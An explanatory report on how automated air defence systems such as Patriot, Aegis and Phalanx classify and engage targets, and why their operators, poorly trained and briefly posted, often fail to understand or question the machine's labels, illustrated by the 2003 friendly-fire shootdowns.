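# Why operators of automated air defence weapons often do not understand them, and what happens when the machine's advice looks wrong

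## What automated air defence weapons do and what is left to the operator

Air defence weapons protect ships, bases, cities and troops from air attack. In a modern system, a radar finds an approaching object, a computer works out what it probably is and how dangerous it is, and a missile or gun destroys it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate such weapons. Operators still sit at the consoles, but much of their work is watching, and they often do not know the rules the computer uses to tell a threat from a friend.

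The weapons fall into two broad families. An area defence system uses surface-to-air missiles to cover a region, a military formation or a group of ships. The best documented is Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the US Army first fielded in 1984 and that now engages aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes its basic unit, the firing battery, as one radar, up to eight launchers and a control shelter, which is the only part with a crew inside during a battle. One operator in the shelter starts and monitors engagements, a second makes sure the battery does not shoot at friendly aircraft, and a third runs the radios. At sea, the US Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles in a similar way, and as with Patriot, its crew can let it run automatically in some circumstances.

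The other family is close-in weapon systems, short-range automatic guns or missile launchers that give a ship or base its last defence, at ranges of up to about 15 kilometres. Phalanx, the most widely deployed, is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own radars. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Goalkeeper, a gun system from the European manufacturer Thales, does the same job. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) says designers created these weapons to respond faster than humans can react.

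### Why the work went to computers

Anti-aircraft gunners once fired large numbers of shells at anything that threatened them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace the move away from this to the 1950s, when long-range bombers forced armies to intercept at a distance, with missiles too expensive to fire in quantity. A person or machine now had to choose the right unit to fire one or two missiles at each target while friendly fighters flew in the same airspace. Attackers then became faster and more numerous. At sea, the turning point came in 1967, when low-flying anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, after which the US Navy developed Phalanx.

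The case for automation is strongest in defence against ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to conduct step by step, and that a mass attack requires a high degree of automation because operators who controlled the system too tightly could be overwhelmed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, makes this argument even though he says he has grown less optimistic about automated weapons over more than 35 years of working with Patriot and similar systems.

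His argument does not apply to every target. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. The early studies in which Hawley took part found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the first guidance to units was not to use it. Bode and Watts object more generally that the demand for faster reactions creates the pressure to automate, and that automation then leaves people even less able to keep up.

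### One object, from radar to impact

Crew and computer divide the work in one of three modes. In manual mode, people do most or all of the task, as Second World War gunners did when they held a plane in their sights by hand. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and ranks targets but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its settings unless a person stops it. These settings are the adjustable values and rules that determine what counts as a threat.

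Services do not use these labels consistently. The US Navy training manual that Mellen (2000) prepared describes an automatic and a "manual" mode for Phalanx, but the "manual" mode is semi-automatic, because the computer still identifies the threat and recommends firing, and the operator only fires the gun.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Crew, by eye or from a radar screen | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
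| Classification | Crew | Computer; crew may check | Computer; crew may check |
| Friend or foe | Crew | Computer or crew | Computer or crew |
| Threat ranking | Crew | Computer | Computer |
| Decision to fire | Crew | Operator | Computer, unless the operator stops it |
| Abort | Crew stops firing | Operator | Operator |

A Patriot battery's computer steers the radar beam electronically through an assigned sector of sky while the antenna stays still. When the beam picks up an approaching object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of one object that the sensors appear to be following. A track is only evidence of an object, because radar interference can produce a track when nothing is there.

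The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria. It may label the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars), for example. The label determines which rules of engagement apply. A crew may be allowed to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence without the permission it would need to fire at an aircraft.

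The system also sends out an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer with a valid code. There are several kinds of code, some encrypted, and the equipment at both ends has to work and hold the right ones. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves very little, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would not reply either. The US Army manual *FM 44-46*, written for soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles, therefore treats a wrong or missing reply as "unknown" rather than "hostile". On Patriot, the crew chooses between automatic and manual identification separately from choosing how the system fires. The battery can label a track as unknown, hostile or one of four grades of friend.

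The computer then ranks the dangerous tracks in a list that the U.S. Army calls the to-be-engaged queue, which appears on both operators' screens. Up to this point, semi-automatic and automatic mode look much the same to the operator. They differ in who starts each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the operator works down the queue, mostly in the computer's order, and presses a switch to engage each target. When the order comes from battalion headquarters, which can direct up to six batteries, an alert appears on the battery's screen and the battery's operator still has to press the switch. In automatic mode, the computer works down the queue itself and may move to the next target if it cannot engage the top one at once. The operators monitor the process and can override the computer, or engage a target they choose while it continues.

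After launch, the radar picks up the outgoing missile and the ground computer steers it towards the target. In the older Patriot missiles, a receiver in the nose picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays it to the ground, where the computer corrects the course. The newer PAC-3 missile has its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. The operator can still abort while the missile is in the air. If the crew shuts off the radar's transmissions, any missile in flight also destroys itself, but the battery then loses its search, tracks and IFF.

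Operators have less chance to reverse a decision with a gun. The Phalanx operator can use an override to break off an engagement, but cannot recall rounds already fired.

### How much time there is

Bode and Watts report that many close-in systems, including Goalkeeper, take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. This figure comes from open sources, including manufacturers' publicity, so it is an indication rather than a measurement. The Russian S-400, a long-range area system, reportedly takes nine to ten seconds.

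An example shows why designers want the weapon to open fire so quickly. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, crosses the last 2 kilometres in 2,000 ÷ 300, or just under 7 seconds. If the weapon detects it at 2 kilometres and takes 6 seconds to open fire, the missile has covered 1,800 metres and is 200 metres from the ship. Detection at 5 kilometres gives nearly 17 seconds, of which about 11 remain once the gun is ready. If a person also needs 3 seconds to read a display and press a button, the missile travels another 900 metres before the gun fires.

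At such speeds, the formal difference between the modes matters less. Bode and Watts point out that an operator who must approve each shot within moments has, in practice, only a brief chance to refuse.

Patriot crews have longer. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that an engagement takes roughly 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total before firing is 50 to 100 seconds, depending mainly on how long the crew takes, while the Iraqi ballistic missiles of the period had flight times of three to seven minutes.

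These numbers are close to those in the best-known real case. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the system classifying the jet as a missile and the jet's destruction. A minute is ten times as long as a close-in gun allows. In that time an operator can call up a track's flight history, repeat a query or ask a neighbouring unit, if he knows which of those checks could expose a mistake.

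### Supervision, and what a supervisor can lack

Engineers call this kind of job supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches an automated process and steps in when needed. The idea came from spaceflight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot fly it by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and computers on board. Hawley and colleagues apply his scheme to air defence. The operator interacts with one computer, which interacts with a second computer that runs the process. The operator sees the outside world only as the machine represents it.

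Sheridan also set out a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the fifth step, where the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. Its automatic mode fits the sixth, where the person has a limited time to veto. The operator's task changes a good deal between the two. He needs a reason to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode he needs a reason to think the computer is wrong, and he has to find it before the missile arrives.

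An operator can judge the system's output only if he has a good enough mental model of how the system decides and when it fails. A driver who knows that cruise control does not detect bends has such a model, and so knows when to brake. An air defence operator's model would cover what makes the computer classify a track as a missile, which settings are in force that day, and which kinds of harmless object meet the same criteria. The operator knowledge gap is the difference between what an operator must know to judge the system's output and what he does know.

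A gap in understanding is easily confused with a lack of information or a lack of time. An operator may understand the system perfectly and still lack information about the situation, such as which friendly aircraft are in the air and where. This was one of the problems facing the battery that shot down the Tornado. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could not see the full picture of the airspace around it. Studying Patriot's software more would not have given them that picture. An operator may also have both the understanding and the information but run out of time.

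Bode and Watts make a similar distinction in listing what a person needs for meaningful control over a weapon: an understanding of how it makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; an understanding of the situation; and the capacity to scrutinise the machine instead of over-trusting it. The last condition requires more than time, since someone with an hour to spare may still defer to the machine.

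The distinction matters because the three problems have different remedies. Training can close a knowledge gap, a data link supplies missing information, and earlier detection or a rule that delays firing gives the operator more time. Each remedy does little for the other two problems, except that training also helps when time is short, because an operator who knows where the system tends to err can use his minute to make the right check.

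Even that advantage disappears once a close-in gun has begun an engagement, because six seconds is too short for anyone to reason about a classification. The operator's knowledge of Phalanx can only help beforehand, when the crew chooses the settings and decides whether to switch the gun to automatic while friendly aircraft are nearby.

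## The classification rules and settings an operator would need to know

Crews of larger systems also make many decisions before any target appears. When a Patriot battery starts up, its operators type values into a series of on-screen tables, or battalion headquarters sends them a common set by data link. The entries record where the radar stands, which places to defend, which parts of the sky friendly aircraft will use and what behaviour counts as hostile. An operator has to know these entries to judge whether the system has labelled a target correctly. He also has to know the rules in the software, which the crew cannot change.

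### From radar measurements to a label

A track needs both a classification (what kind of object it is) and an identification (whose side it is on). *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army handbook, lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar, although both use some of the same facts.

Public documents give the most detail about identification. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual describes a points system. The computer compares a track's location, speed, IFF replies and electronic emissions with stored criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. A track gains points for behaving as a friend should, for example by coming from a friendly area or keeping to a safe-passage corridor. It loses points for coming from a hostile area or entering a prohibited zone. If the crew has authorised it, a track also loses points for jamming or appearing suddenly on the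 radar. The zones are volumes of air, so altitude also affects the score. Every few seconds the computer totals the points and labels the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. A valid reply to an encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4, overrides the score and makes the track a "true friend".

The Army keeps the point values secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the computer labels a track hostile when its total is −5 or lower. A friendly jet has come from a friendly area (+3), strayed into a restricted zone (−4) and started jamming enemy radars (−6). Its total is −7, so the computer labels it hostile. If the settings instead subtract only 2 for the zone and 3 for the jamming, the total is −2 and the computer labels the jet "unknown" for the same behaviour.

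Patriot holds three complete sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war, and the crew or the battalion chooses which to use. The Army advises neighbouring batteries to use the same set, because otherwise they may give the same aircraft conflicting labels.

Another setting, the weapons control status, determines whether a label can lead to a launch. In automatic mode under "weapons free", the computer may engage both hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing by itself, though an operator can still fire at a hostile track. With the milder points, the computer may therefore engage the jet in the example under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

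The label also does not show how close the decision was. Patriot has four grades of friend but only one of hostile, so a track that barely crosses the hostile threshold gets the same label as one far beyond it.

### Why designers draw the envelope wide

To classify a track as a missile, the computer checks whether its flight falls within an envelope, meaning a range of speeds, heights and paths. Designers can't match this envelope exactly to enemy missiles, because missiles of one type fly differently depending on where the enemy launches them, a radar's first measurements are rough, and the next enemy may own a different type. A narrow envelope would miss some real missiles, but a broad one includes friendly aircraft that happen to fly like a missile for a few moments.

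Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were based on the many different missiles of this kind available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 met the criteria as it began its descent towards base.

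Some invented figures show how this can happen. One type of missile dives at 600 to 900 metres per second, at an angle of 30 to 60 degrees. Another glides in at 250 to 400 metres per second, at 5 to 20 degrees. A single envelope covering both types would span speeds of 250 to 900 metres per second and angles of 5 to 60 degrees. A jet descending at 260 metres per second on a 6-degree slope falls inside it. If the enemy has only the diving type, programmers could narrow the envelope to fit that type, which would exclude the jet. But if intelligence officers are wrong and the enemy also has the gliding type, those missiles would fall outside the envelope too.

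How often a "missile" label is right depends on the traffic as well as the rules. Suppose the traffic is 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles (these numbers are also invented). Broad rules that catch 99% of the missiles and mislabel 1% of the aircraft produce, on average, 9.9 correct "missile" labels and 10 false ones, so about half are right. Tighter rules that catch 95% of the missiles and mislabel 0.1% of the aircraft produce an average of 9.5 correct labels and 1 false one, so about nine in ten are right.

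If the rules correctly label a share *d* of *M* missiles and mislabel a share *f* of *A* aircraft as missiles, the share of "missile" labels that are correct is *dM* ÷ (*dM* + *fA*). The next table applies this formula to both sets of rules for different numbers of missiles.

| Invented traffic | Correct "missile" labels, broad rules | Correct "missile" labels, tighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 aircraft, 100 missiles | 91% | 99% |
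| 1,000 aircraft, 10 missiles | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 aircraft, 1 missile | 9% | 49% |
| 1,000 aircraft, no missiles | 0% | 0% |

An operator would see the same label, "missile", in every one of these cases. The label doesn't show which rules produced it or how many friendly aircraft are nearby, so he must already know both to judge it.

The tighter rules are not always better. With 10 missiles, they prevent 9 false labels on aircraft but miss 0.4 more missiles on average. They are the better choice unless a missed missile is more than about 22 times as bad as a mislabelled aircraft (9 ÷ 0.4). In a mass attack with 100 missiles and only 100 friendly aircraft in the air, they prevent 0.9 false labels and miss 4 more missiles, so the broad rules look much more attractive. A false label also does not always lead to a lost aircraft, since an IFF reply or an alert operator may still stop the engagement.

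Checking IFF adds less protection than it seems to, because a missing reply may already have contributed to the label. The Ministry of Defence lists the lack of a reply among the characteristics Patriot used to identify hostile missiles. An operator who sees a missile label and treats the missing reply as confirmation may therefore be counting the same fact twice.

The average error rate also does not show how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose that a valid IFF reply always prevents a missile label, and that 20 of the 1,000 aircraft have broken IFF equipment. All 10 false labels then fall on those 20 aircraft. Each has a one in two chance of being labelled a missile, and its pilot may not know that the equipment has failed.

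### What Aegis and Patriot do by themselves

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how Patriot and the Navy's Aegis divide up these functions. Aegis crews work with "doctrines", stored rules that they can switch on for particular jobs. The table follows that comparison, except for the entry on how Patriot removes tracks, which comes from the U.S. Army's manual.

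| Job | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Query IFF | IFF doctrine, within a chosen area | Part of automatic identification |
| Decide friend or hostile | Identification doctrine, from location, speed, course and IFF | Automatic identification, from location, speed, emissions and IFF |
| Remove unwanted tracks | Drop-Track doctrine, for tracks that meet set criteria, such as weather clutter | Operator drops single tracks; battalion computer drops the least threatening when its memory is full |
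| Find threats for a person to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic mode |
| Fire unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic mode |

The names can mislead. Auto SM only alerts the crew to a threat, and a person still has to engage it, though the name suggests automatic firing of the Standard Missile (SM), the Navy's main air defence missile. Auto-Special is the doctrine that fires by itself.

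An Aegis crew can switch on the first three doctrines separately or together, so it has to know which are running and, for IFF, in which area. Drop-Track needs particular care because, if its criteria are too wide, it will remove a real aircraft from the display along with the clutter, and operators will have no track to question.

Patriot has fewer switches, but they still allow 24 combinations of settings (4 × 2 × 3). Identification can be done in four ways, by hand or automatically with any of the three sets of points. There are two ways to start an engagement and three weapons control statuses. Any zones drawn on the map add further combinations.

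The two services also use similar functions differently. Kahn and colleagues note that several sailors may work on identifying one track by hand even while Aegis is in an automatic mode. They quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. Army soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles learned to treat a contact that gave no correct reply as "unknown". An operator therefore has to know his own service's rule for a missing reply as well as the machine's.

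### How settings combine

In automatic mode, the computer fires when the track has the right label, the weapons control status allows an engagement, the predicted point of impact is within reach, and a launcher is ready. If only one of these conditions is missing, the battery holds fire and looks safe, but whoever then supplies that condition will cause it to fire, even without meaning to.

Launcher status is the clearest example. Hawley reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look at each target. In semi-automatic mode, a launcher brought from standby to ready doesn't fire until an operator presses the engage switch, but in automatic mode it fires if a target is already waiting. In 2003 a battalion officer ordered this step, intending only to prepare, and a Patriot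 missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

A no-fire zone works only if two settings are on. A crew might mark an area as weapons hold because friendly tankers refuel fighters there. The software applies that status only if the crew has activated the zone in a table and turned on a general switch called "areas enable". If that switch is off, the status of the surrounding area applies inside the zone too. An operator who remembers drawing the zone may wrongly believe that it protects the tankers.

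A battery does not treat its own position as a place to defend unless someone has entered it in its list of places to defend. The time an operator has to review a target in automatic mode is also a setting, from 0 to 30 seconds. At zero, the computer may fire as soon as the other conditions are met. Even with a longer interval, the operator may be looking at targets in an outdated order, because his screen does not reorder the queue until he presses a switch. His only warning that the actual order has changed is a blinking track number.

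Just before launch, the computer runs one more IFF check. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply to certain unencrypted queries puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is out of action, the computer skips the check and continues the engagement. The battery therefore loses this last safeguard just when its other information about friendly aircraft is poorest.

The "process for engagement" switch at battalion headquarters hands a track to the computer, which then chooses the battery and the moment to engage. Pressing the switch also removes any hold or cease-fire on that track. An officer who does not know this could lift a hold that someone else had placed for a good reason.

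Consoles also do not all show the same settings. Battalion headquarters can change a battery's weapons control status by data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change automatically. If a battery narrows the sector that its radar searches, headquarters receives an alert, but its map still shows the old boundaries.

### What a close-in gun tests

A close-in gun uses far less information. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes Phalanx as a stand-alone weapon for use against anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft that have got past the ship's main defences. The text's list of steps for the gun does not include an IFF query.

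Phalanx classifies a track by its movement, which the gun's own radars measure. It checks whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. It does not check where the object came from, whether it is following an agreed corridor, or whether it is carrying friendly personnel. The tests are based on the assumption that anything so fast, so close and on such a course is an attacker. That is reasonable for a warship alone in a missile attack, but much less so for one with its own helicopters in the air.

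The crew can make up for some of this in advance. It can adjust the speed limits within the permitted range, block sectors where the gun must not fire, and decide when to leave the gun in automatic mode. Each choice involves the same trade-off as Patriot's envelope. Suppose, using invented speeds, that the lower limit is 100 metres per second, so a friendly helicopter returning at 70 is too slow to qualify as a target. The crew then hears of attack drones that fly at 50 metres per second and lowers the limit to 40. The drones now qualify, but so does the helicopter, which is on a course that would hit the ship because it is coming in to land. This problem has become more pressing as the gun's list of targets has grown. A later version of Phalanx, Block 1B, added an infrared camera and can also engage small boats, small aircraft and helicopters.

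Blocking a sector would protect the helicopter but leave a gap in the defence. The crew has to remember the gap, and turn the ship or reopen the sector if an attack comes from that side.

### Logic from a different weapon

Better settings would not solve every problem, because Patriot's automatic mode inherited its logic from the Safeguard anti-missile system. Safeguard's crew gave permission to begin, and the computer then fought most of the battle. Hawley, who learned of the inheritance from an engineer at Patriot's main contractor, thinks this design was sensible for a nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted very high risks. Even broad rules would seldom have produced a false label for Safeguard, because *A* in the formula above was close to zero, whereas for Patriot it may be in the hundreds.

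Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence an engagement while the computer is conducting it. The Army's 1987 manual lists a fair number of controls. During a battle, a crew can change the set of points, switch zones on and off, or relabel a track as a friend, which makes it ineligible for engagement. But most of these controls change the rules for a whole area, and some require the operator to work through tables on a screen. Relabelling or holding a single track is quick enough to use during an engagement, but it only allows a veto by an operator who has already decided that the computer is wrong.

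This matters because the logic is brittle, meaning it tends to fail abruptly in situations its designers did not provide for. Hawley explains that such rules are black and white and handle ambiguous cases badly. Under the invented envelope described earlier, a jet descending at 251 metres per second would be classified as a missile, but at 249 it would not. A person watching the jet would notice that it had barely changed, that it was heading for a friendly airfield and that other jets had returned the same way an hour before. The rules can use only the facts someone thought to include. Systems that learn their criteria from data have a different version of this problem. In Patriot's case, the operators have to deal with the ambiguous cases, and they can do so only if they have the time and expertise.

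The Army first advised against using the automatic mode, but by February 1987 its manual called that mode the preferred way to fight because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. Kahn and colleagues found that guidance from 2002, the year before the invasion of Iraq, made it the default.

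## Why operators often do not understand the system they run

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot ran in automatic mode by default, and the Army had not taught its crews that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The best-documented reasons why crews did not understand the system are how the Army trained and posted them, and how it handled faults that its own tests had exposed. Secrecy, the size of the software and the design of the screens probably mattered too, but there is less evidence about them.

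### A warning in 1992

Patriot fought Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode during the Gulf War of 1991, and the Army was proud of its performance. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft that the computer had misidentified, but Patriot had not shot any down. Hawley was then studying automation in air defence command for the Army's air defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas. He compared research on how people supervise automated machinery with what he knew of Patriot, and concluded that the Army would have trouble if it kept using automatic mode. By his own account, he "got nowhere" with the people developing the system and its training. He put the argument into an unpublished paper and moved to other work when the project ended late that year.

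In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley and colleagues argue that a supervisor tends to lose track of the situation and lose skills he no longer uses. They add that nobody had worked out what the supervisor's job in air defence was, or how to train someone for it.

According to Hawley, the Army did the opposite after 1991, cutting both the experience level of its crews and their training. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, and a warrant officer on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the old paper had "predicted everything that happened".

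That story rests on Hawley's word, and the published version dates from 2005, after the shootdowns. He does not claim to have foreseen particular accidents. He says his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make with a machine but very weak at predicting when or how often. But the Army could have learned of the danger from other sources. Specialists had written at length about the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and about the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed the reports on Patriot from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, and found no mention of either event.

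### Known faults that crews did not hear about

The same review reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers treated this as a technical problem and looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence. Their software updates did not fully solve it, and in the meantime the information did not reach operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures.

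Hawley found that the Army had assumed operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, though nobody had tested whether they could. The operators, meanwhile, still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army and the operators were each relying on the other to catch mistakes, so neither was checking for them.

Trying to fix the software was reasonable, but the Army also needed to teach crews about its faults, because crews had to work around any fault that engineers had not yet removed.

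The way it tested systems made this less likely. Testers classed soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from the performance of the system. When people made mistakes in a test, officials tended to call them isolated training problems that someone could fix later, but usually nobody did. The evaluators also relied on questionnaires, which are poor at revealing gaps in knowledge because operators who are new to a function often "don't know what they don't know".

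All this rested on a belief that automated systems can be run by less skilled crews. Patriot's developers expected automation to remove many of the human errors seen in older systems and to reduce training. The computer does take over most of the routine work, but the operator still has to recognise cases that its rules do not cover. Operators who tracked aircraft by hand learned how aircraft move by doing the job, whereas a Patriot operator has to judge the computer's interpretation of that movement, often without ever having interpreted it himself.

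The role of contractors and secrecy is less clear. Even Hawley had to ask a contractor's engineer about the origins of the automatic mode. Patriot's point values are secret, and so is the full report of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. This does not prove that secrecy kept crews ignorant, because soldiers with the right clearance can read secret documents. The Army already had the information about misclassification but did not include it in the course.

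### Software that changes faster than the course

A software update can make a Patriot operator's experience misleading. An employee of RTX, the company that makes Patriot, says in its article *Patriot missile defense system* (2025) that "enhancements are constantly being added". The Army receives the larger changes as numbered software versions called Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs). The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reported in 2013 that PDB-7 did better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others, and put the details in a classified report. An operator who had learned to trust the old version against a certain kind of missile needed to know whether the new one was worse against it.

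How well operators understand a system depends less on the size of its software than on how many rules and settings interact, and on whether anyone revises the training when they change. Air defence programs are very large, and the software for NATO's air defence command centres in Europe runs to 13 million lines, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Raytheon's Air Defense System for NATO Uses 13 Million Lines*. That count is a poor measure of difficulty because operators do not read code, and a long program can follow simple rules.

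In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (2014), Cobb, Brent and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Brooks and colleagues, which concluded that the Army had not re-analysed training needs during or after major upgrades to Patriot. The 2014 paper also criticises the method the Army would have used. That method divides a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks and the tasks into steps, and then teaches the steps, so the connections between tasks get lost. A soldier could pass separate tests on automatic mode and on launcher status without learning how the two combine.

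The equipment is still changing. The Army is connecting Patriot to IBCS, a command system that lets crews use radars and launchers across a network. Sherman (2025), in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*, reported that soldiers had used it to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles that October. A new radar is further behind. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, from its fiscal year 2025 report, rated the radar "not currently suitable", citing low reliability and the time it takes to set up and move. Cobb and colleagues expected a long changeover in which soldiers would work with old and new equipment side by side, and those soldiers would need a mental model of each.

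### A label without its reasons

Patriot does not show why it gave a track its label, so an operator who doubts the label has to call up the track's data and know what to look for. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board counted the displays among the causes of the 2003 shootdowns.

A display like this can also limit what an operator learns. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that machines that filter information can stop experts from using their skill and beginners from acquiring any. For example, an operator who watches 500 correctly labelled tracks learns that the labels are usually right, but not which speeds and angles produce a missile label, so he has no way of noticing that the next track is a borderline case.

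Klein made this point about automated systems in general and gave no measurements of Patriot crews. It fits what soldiers later told researchers in 2019, that identifying tracks became harder for operators who knew less about how different objects fly.

### Nine months to qualify

The figures on training time are more reliable. Hawley and colleagues asked Patriot specialists how long the Army took to train a beginner to be a qualified operator, and compared the answers with figures for two similar jobs.

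| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot enlisted operator, senior grade | 10 to 18 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en-route centre | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues conclude that the two other organisations prepare people for more than three times as long as the American one. This is true of officers, but the Israeli figure for enlisted operators, which comes from adding up the stages in their account, is much closer to the American figure. Israeli officers take so long partly because they first serve as enlisted operators.

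How the soldiers spent the time may matter more. The American enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it covered maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that leaves fewer than 380 hours for learning to fight an air battle. Four months in a unit adds about 700 hours, if all of them are useful practice. Hawley and colleagues cite one estimate that it takes 5,000 hours to reach the lowest level of expertise in a complex job, and another of 10,000. These are rules of thumb, and an operator may not need to be an expert in that sense, but the total of about 1,100 hours is far below either.

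Israeli operators trained only for the air battle. They took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The controllers trained at an academy with roughly two instructors for each student, then spent two to three years as apprentices.

American crews spent much of their training on drills. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised these "rote drills", wanted "the exercise of high-level judgment" instead, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard. Drills work well for setting up a battery, where the steps always come in the same order and an instructor can time them, but in an air battle the right step depends on what is happening. Hawley and colleagues write that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

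They explain the harm in terms of mental models. People without a good model follow the instructions they were given, which is enough while everything works. Trainees who aren't given a model make up their own, which may be wrong. Crews who are good at the routines also tend to think they are ready for combat.

The Army changed its courses after 2003. Trainees now practise cases like the ones in Iraq and learn how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses had not become substantially longer, and a series of test results suggests the changes were not enough.

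*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports observations of a unit preparing for a 2006 trial of PDB-6, software meant to correct problems seen in Iraq. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance objectives. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent during the trial. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, but the request to release the software mostly ignored this finding.

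DOT&E judged in 2013 that training was still inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, and said the same had been true in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. After trials of PDB-8 ended in November 2017, it reported "long-standing shortfalls" in training, along with new problems with how well the equipment suited its users. By then the complaint had lasted through four versions of the software and more than ten years. The public reports give no scores, so they do not show how far short the crews fell.

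### Short postings and rare failures

Even well-trained operators need time at the console, and Army careers do not give them much. Hawley says that operators and crews move on before they become truly proficient. His 2007 review also found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the battery's control shelter and at battalion headquarters. Before the PDB-7 test, DOT&E saw many of the test unit's experienced operators leave for units that were about to deploy. Their replacements were often beginners, and skill varied widely across the unit.

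Staying longer would help less than one might expect, because most hours on watch are uneventful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile once in 2,000 hours on average, at random times. An operator who spends 1,000 hours at the console has a 61% chance of never seeing it happen (e^−0.5). If engineers then halved the error rate, there would be fewer accidents, but that chance would rise to 78% (e^−0.25), so more operators would never have seen the computer fail.

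In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commander at Fort Bliss, began the Army's human-factors inquiry with an email that described the problem of alertness as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Simulators can reproduce some of the failures that crews have not experienced, but only those that someone has thought of. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Jens Rasmussen, add that once an unusual event enters the training programme, crews get used to it and treat it as routine. A crew that has practised the 2003 cases ten times may be very good at recognising those cases. Hawley writes that in later tests of Patriot software, errors of the 2003 kind occurred particularly when events departed from the script.

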